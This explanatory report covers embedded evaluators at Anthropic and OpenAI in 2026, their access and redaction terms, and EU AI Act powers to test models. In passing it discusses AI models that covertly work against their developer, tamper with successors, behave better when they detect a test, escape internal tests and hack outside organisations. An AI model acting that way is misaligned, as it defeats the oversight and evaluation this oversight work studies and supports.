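In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams from outside organisations work inside their offices, using company computers and some internal records. Embedded evaluators can examine things that API tests cannot reveal, such as what happened during training and how employees responded to warnings. They also depend more on the company, which can decide who enters the building, which files they open and whom they talk to.

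### Why evaluators wanted to move inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

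Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. Employees often use a model long before customers do, and during that time a model with aims its developer didn't intend could run without permission on the company's computers or tamper with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

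Better API access would solve part of the problem, since a developer can also serve model versions saved during training. But an API can't show whether anyone acted on an overnight alert. Records of a model's everyday work also help with the third problem, because a model doing a job for an employee has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument, as it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

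Evaluators can find some faults in a company's internal practices from outside. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, using some non-public material. It found the evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. But a review like this starts from the argument the company has chosen to make, so an embedded team has a better chance of finding what the company left out.

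### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that the company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although bank supervisors act for the state. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge and objects that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

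*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. Neither "employee-like" nor "employee-level" access has a settled meaning. An employee in sales may have no access to training records, while one on the risk assessment team may see most of them.

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would check the evidence and whether staff had kept to the conditions. For tests of its safeguards, OpenAI proposed grey-box access, which is less than many of its employees presumably have. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and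 could request redactions.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states more specifically that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have.

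Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information. The company explains that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training or computing power. It wants evaluators to study this material and publish reasoned conclusions.

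Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's two reports of 5 November are the first published results from its closer access to Anthropic. They are at best a partial test of the October arrangement, because the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations.

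The access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of only the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

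### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and on the evaluators' announcements.

| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
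| Goodfire | Problems in training runs that show up in a model's internal workings | Continuing collaboration | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from rewards for good results | A first phase covering that one run | Versions saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records |
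| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, earlier transcripts, safety-case documents |

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring as well.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

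The next table compares the other terms for Apollo and Transluce. A dash means the comparison doesn't cover that term for that organization, though the term may still exist.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | – | None; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
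| Redaction | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI receives the report early and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | – | Transluce first asks its contact at OpenAI, then executives and a committee of the board; it can also approach the committee directly |
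| Publication | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions, limitations and questions it couldn't assess | One report, with results for released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as the start date, so the six-week pilot will end around mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March if they began with the announcement.

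Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models and ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant that access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

The most restrictive term concerns internal-only models, which OpenAI's staff use but customers can't. Transluce will examine at least one but isn't allowed to publish anything about the results. If it found that OpenAI's tests detect deception well in released models but miss most of it in the internal one, its public report could include only the first finding. Apollo's main argument for embedding was that serious risks can arise while a model is still internal, so the restriction keeps some of the evidence that embedding was supposed to provide from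 the public.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it is assessing. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and outsiders who see only the public report can't tell whether the committee responded adequately to findings left out of it.

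### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that nobody read a monitoring system's alerts over a holiday weekend. If Apollo finds 40 unopened alerts in the system's records, it doesn't need OpenAI's attestation, although OpenAI may still ask for redactions. But if the engineer describes a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test, there may be no record, and Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm something embarrassing to the company.

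This check is reasonable because the engineer might be repeating a rumour, or might not know that another team had read the alerts. A formal statement also commits the company to an account that later evidence could contradict. The rule is less convincing when two or three employees independently describe the same event, which a journalist or an accident investigator might well consider enough to report. OpenAI could let Apollo publish such accounts as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply.

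### What readers learn from a refusal or a redaction

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will similarly report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It may also disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

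These rights make it riskier for a company to hide something. If a refusal appears in a public report, journalists, legislators or the board may ask why, so the company may prefer to grant the request. The rights also keep readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a complete one.

Reporting that a company refused to share certain files does little to replace the missing evidence. Suppose one in ten of the files that an evaluator requests would reveal a serious problem, and the company refuses 60% of requests for those files and 20% of requests for harmless ones. A quarter of the refused files would then contain a serious problem, compared with a tenth of all the files requested. A refusal would be a reason for suspicion, but most refused files would still be harmless. Readers of a real report don't know these percentages, so they can't work out how suspicious to be.

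Evaluators also can't report that a company refused to share a file if they never knew the file existed. Conversations with employees and access to internal messages matter partly because they help evaluators learn what to ask for.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available example of how redactions work in practice. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It warned, however, that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which weakens the report more than the amount of redacted text does. Readers could take METR's word for a count of incidents, but they need to see evidence that experts could reasonably interpret differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on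 its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive for this study, which examined how AI speeds up research. A description of what worked best at Anthropic could well help a competitor, and faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks that METR was assessing.

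In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which usually lack the detail needed to copy those methods. Published evidence also lets scientists outside the companies help set safety standards and lets everyone judge the evaluators' work. A company would find it harder to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator if experts could check the evaluator's reasoning.

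Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this standard, although METR didn't publish its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could interpret those findings about as well as she could. A careful reader couldn't do the same with the Anthropic assessment, because it was heavily redacted.

### The terms against the five conditions of the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation on 18 September, after the companies' promises and before either set of agreements. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR or Transluce, which have an interest in better terms. The table compares the letter's five minimum conditions with the terms that followed.

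| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on findings | METR controls its methods and conclusions, but Gyges questions its independence | Transluce has editorial control within its restrictions and takes no payment; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
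| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report their disagreements | Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture | Four organisations, mostly studying different questions |
| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with direct contact with the board and only narrow, temporary redactions | METR can report redactions, but they removed most of its best evidence | Apollo and Transluce can explain their limits, and Transluce can contact a board committee but can't publish results on internal-only models |
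| Protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority | OpenAI decides on more access for Transluce, and the follow-up isn't final |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Close to this, by Anthropic's description | Well short of this for Transluce, by its own account |

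Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to the access the signatories want, but both companies fall short on openness. The signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. But OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which could include an ordinary error rate.

A time limit on redactions would improve both arrangements. Details of how Anthropic's researchers used AI in October 2026 could help a competitor now but will probably be much less valuable in a year or two. If the agreement required Anthropic to release them at that point unless it could show they were still sensitive, other scientists could check METR's reasoning. Their checks would come too late to influence decisions about the models METR studied, but they would show how far to trust METR's next assessment.

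Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract. A company that dislikes a report can let the agreement expire and choose another evaluator instead of suing. Transluce removes one source of pressure by refusing payment, but its hope of broader access in 2027 is another.

### Objections to the arrangements

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the pilots far weaker than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope of the access and said that only two of the organisations seemed able to have substantive conversations with employees. She values these conversations because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

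Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of letting companies supervise themselves. Whatever the reasons for those firings, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

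According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers have called the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI acted without being forced to, but he doesn't think the pilots fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, though he hopes the pilots will lead OpenAI to fulfil it.

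Anthropic's broader access hasn't satisfied every critic either. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to supervise Anthropic and is too close to it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that a financial auditor with similar ties would be allowed to do the job. These ties are a good reason to use several evaluators with different backgrounds, but they didn't stop METR from publicly criticising the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report.

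### The case for starting with a limited pilot

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

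Starting small is sensible for security. An internal messaging system may contain passwords, unreleased plans and private conversations about colleagues, and a company that gave four outside organisations full access at once might not notice a leak. A six-week pilot also lets both sides find practical problems, such as slow approvals or a shortage of computing power, before they begin a longer assessment under the same arrangements.

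These arguments justify limits on what evaluators can copy and how many people get access, but they don't explain why Transluce can't publish even a redacted summary of results on an internal-only model, or why an employee can't approach Apollo in confidence. If OpenAI intends the pilots as a first step, it could say now which restrictions it will lift in 2027 and what the evaluators would have to show first. Without such a plan, it could keep renewing the pilots with the same restrictions.

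### Why access alone is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluators' results useful once companies have promised to let them in. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has also argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees guessed how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. An evaluator who simply repeated their estimate could have reported a twelvefold acceleration. METR, which was working at Anthropic as an evaluator, treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

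Its main estimate instead came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 those scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

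Most of the team estimated a rate of about two for well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or three would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a figure they described as subjective. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Evaluators can therefore have months of access and still be left with a wide range of estimates, because nobody inside the company knows the correct figure.

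Evaluators can make their access more useful by writing down beforehand which claim they are testing and what result would count against it. An evaluator with the records can confirm or refute the claim that "staff reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours between July and September", but "Anthropic manages its risks responsibly" is too vague to test. Cotra warns that most of the companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for this, so she wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

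An embedded team would face the same problem with the benefits tool. The team might find training examples in which foreign birth certificates appear mostly in fraud cases, which would plausibly explain the gap in referrals. To show that those examples caused the gap, the team would still have to retrain a copy of the model without them and rerun the 2,000 pairs of applications.

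## EU law on access for evaluators

EU law gives regulators strong powers to test AI models. The requirements for developers to admit outside evaluators are mostly in a voluntary code. Researchers who test without an invitation get very little protection.

| What a law could do | What EU law has | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Let a regulator test | AI Act, mainly Articles 74 and 92 | The European Commission, national authorities and the experts they appoint |
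| Make developers admit evaluators | A commitment in the Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the developer selects |
| Protect uninvited researchers | A few exceptions in other laws | People who meet the conditions of each exception, none of which gives a right to test |

The Commission's online edition of the AI Act includes the July 2026 amendments. The provisions that matter most to evaluators are Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations, Articles 74 and 75 on AI systems, and Article 101 on fines.

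### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a developer must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office run its own tests to check compliance when the information it received under Article 91 isn't enough. The Office can also run tests to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

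The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. Suppose a developer reports that its new model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but customers keep getting past the refusals. An evaluation could then proceed as follows:

1. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, sends it a formal alert.
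2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the company.
3. The Commission chooses who will do the testing. It can appoint experts from the scientific panel, from a list compiled through an open call, or through ordinary procurement.
4. The Commission adopts a decision that gives its reasons, sets a deadline and specifies the access it wants.
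5. The developer provides the access, and the evaluators run their tests.
6. If the tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
7. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

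In the fourth step, the Commission can ask for more than an API account. The regulation lists the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a low rate limit need not prevent it from sending the 30,000 queries needed to search for a 1-in-10,000 failure. To keep its queries secret, it can require the developer to turn off logging that would record them.

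These powers have limits. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights if a helpful-only version of the model would be enough for the test. The Commission also needs a reason to begin investigating, whereas an embedded evaluator may notice a problem nobody suspected.

A developer can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million.

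In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach.

### Who can test for the Commission

The best-qualified evaluators may have trouble proving their independence. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared owners, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI.

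The rule doesn't exclude such organisations automatically, and the Commission could decide that an unpaid pilot leaves an evaluator independent enough. But evaluators gain experience of closed models mainly through agreements with the companies, and those agreements may count against their independence. The developer can object to the choice of an expert but can't veto it.

### Whether a contract can block an evaluation

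A private contract can't block an Article 92 evaluation. The developer has a legal duty to provide access, and the implementing regulation requires that access to be free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. A ban on jailbreaking in the terms of service would be such a constraint if the Commission wanted to test the model's safeguards. The developer also couldn't avoid the duty by promising a business partner to keep the model's design secret.

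Trade secret law doesn't entitle the developer to refuse the Commission's request either, because the Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful when EU law requires or allows it. A developer that thinks the Commission has asked for too much can challenge the decision in court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A more practical obstacle is that the Commission can't send inspectors to copy weights stored on servers in the United States. It would have to rely on fines and its power to remove the model from the EU market, which may not worry a company with few European customers.

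Contracts matter more when an outside evaluator holds the evidence. Articles 91 and 92 apply to the developer, so the Commission would ask the developer for the evaluator's report. The evaluator might want to approach the Commission itself, but OpenAI's published confidentiality terms make no exception for volunteering information to a regulator.

EU whistleblower law may fill that gap. Since August 2026, it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act they learned about through their work, including workers at a company's contractors and suppliers. A confidentiality agreement can't remove this protection. However, it covers only individuals who reasonably believe the law has been broken, and it may not help an evaluator in California whose contract is governed by American law.

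### National authorities and the benefits tool

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. These public bodies check whether products comply with EU law. Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data used for training and testing, through an API where appropriate. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

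General EU product law, which Article 74 extends to AI, also lets these authorities obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it to gather evidence. Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. An authority could therefore probably open an account under another name and send the benefits tool 2,000 pairs of invented applications. The supplier wouldn't know its tool was being tested, and a ban on reverse engineering in its terms of service wouldn't make the test unlawful.

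If the authority suspected that the underlying model was at fault, it might face the same obstacle as the city's auditor, because the supplier can't hand over information the developer never gave it. Under Article 75, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This power is much stronger than the supplier's right to assistance under Article 25(4), which has no procedure for a developer that refuses to negotiate.

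If the model's developer also sells the tool that runs on it, however, the AI Office is in most cases the only supervisor under the 2026 amendments. A national authority that suspects a breach can only refer the case to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the AI Office to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and appoint outside experts and auditors.

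The university team has none of these powers, but anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. A careful report on 6-point differences in referral rates could lead it to investigate. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it doesn't have to run the test or let the team take part.

### What the regulators must keep secret

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Experts appointed by the Commission accept similar duties.

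These rules weaken a developer's argument that secrecy prevents it from giving a regulator access. They also mean the public may learn very little from an official evaluation. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish the results, and other researchers can't repeat the analysis once the Commission has deleted the data. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as a deliberate arrangement in which more sensitive information goes to fewer people.

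When the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the company has to justify its confidentiality claims. The Commission can require it to support each claim document by document, supply a redacted version, and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. When the Commission wants to disclose something, the company has a week to object, and the Commission then decides whether to disclose it.

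A company cannot simply label a whole file confidential. The Commission both investigates the company and rules on its confidentiality claims, but the company can challenge those rulings in court.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The articles of the AI Act don't expressly require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. An explanatory recital mentions "independent external testing", but only "as appropriate".

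The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter has separate rules for testing before and after release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's commitment | Have qualified outsiders test for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests | Give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access |
| Exceptions | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |
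| Model versions | Suitable access for the test, including versions with few safeguards | The most capable released version and the one with the fewest safeguards, with chains of thought if available |
| Publication | No fixed limit on the developer's review | The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days |
| Retaliation | No separate promise | No legal or technical retaliation if the evaluator meets the conditions |

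To use the first exception, the developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant abilities. The developer must also not foresee any new way the new model could cause serious harm, or know of any design change that would increase the risk. This spares developers another full assessment after every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and quick tests of ability could miss a change in behaviour, such as a greater tendency to deceive.

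The other exception applies when the developer has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. To be suitable, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. A developer whose publication terms deterred good evaluators might still try to use this exception, but the developer would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

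The Code's rules are more generous to evaluators after a model's release. The developer promises not to retaliate against evaluators by legal or technical means. Technical retaliation would include closing an evaluator's account, so the Code covers both the legal and the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The developer also promises not to train its models on evaluators' questions or the answers without their permission.

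In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The 30-day limit has an exception for findings whose publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The limit is still much better for evaluators than OpenAI's published approval clause, which has no deadline.

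The main weakness of these promises is that they benefit evaluators whom the developer has selected. The developer must publish its selection criteria, but it decides who meets them. The Code doesn't clearly protect a red-teamer who opens an ordinary account without applying, or a bias researcher whose subject falls outside the systemic risks it covers. The university team studying benefit applications would probably get nothing from the Code.

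Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive confidentiality agreement could therefore keep a critical report from reaching the AI Office. The AI Office could still demand the report from the developer under Article 91 if it knew or suspected that the report existed.

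### Who signed, and what the others must do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to obey the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects such companies to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

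The other way to comply with Article 55 need not involve outside evaluators. A developer could argue that a separate internal team, with its own budget and direct access to the board, tests the model as well as outsiders would. The AI Office might reject that argument, but it would have to show that the developer's evaluation fell short of Article 55, which is harder than showing that the developer broke a commitment.

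Signing the Code also has some legal effect, because the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when it sets a fine. But an evaluator who is refused access probably can't sue, because the Code is a commitment to the regulator, not a contract with evaluators.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It describes informal compliance talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

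The Commission used the formal powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission didn't name the recipients.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" after their agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and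 whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It doesn't appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation. In November, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers signed an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines to follow the information requests. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

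Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff in July. It can hire outside experts, but it would struggle to examine several developers at once the way METR's six-person team is examining Anthropic.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents in which a model escapes from a test, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased model that breaks out of an internal test.

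The Commission has a good reply, at least for released models, because Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Stan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using. The developer's argument is stronger for a model that the company never releases, and Apollo Research thinks serious risks can first appear in such models.

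In September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about a model that the company uses only internally.

The postponed rules for high-risk systems start much later.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
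| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including benefits tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |

A national authority can make little use of its right to a high-risk system's data until December 2027, when the requirements it would check start to apply. A city that buys a benefits tool before then needs an audit clause, and will still need one afterwards, because most suppliers will assess their own conformity and an authority may never inspect that tool.

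### Researchers whom nobody invited

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to test a model and no general protection from its developer. The closest it comes is a recital in the 2026 amending regulation, which bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children. The recital accepts red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. A tester in a country without such a defence could still face prosecution.

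The Trade Secrets Directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, or while exercising their freedom of expression. A researcher who published evidence that a developer had hidden a dangerous fault could rely on this protection if the developer sued over its secrets. The protection wouldn't stop the developer from closing the researcher's account, and it may not defeat a separate claim for breach of contract.

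### The Digital Services Act as a model

EU law has a procedure for giving outside researchers access to a company's data against its wishes, but it was written for social media and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to services that the Commission has designated as "very large", with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vetted researchers have been able to apply for these companies' internal data since October 2025.

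A researcher usually applies to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections, or the platform's measures against them. The researcher must commit to publishing the results free of charge.

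If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

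A similar rule for AI would put the university team in a much stronger position. At present, the developer can refuse the team's request for log-probabilities without giving a reason. Under such a rule, it would have to explain how the log-probabilities would reveal its model's design. It might then offer them only for the words "refer" and "do not refer", and a regulator would decide whether that was enough.

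The Digital Services Act also shows that the law can override terms of service. Article 40 separately entitles qualified researchers, including those at non-profit groups, to publicly accessible data on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X obstructed this access, including through terms that barred researchers from collecting the data automatically.

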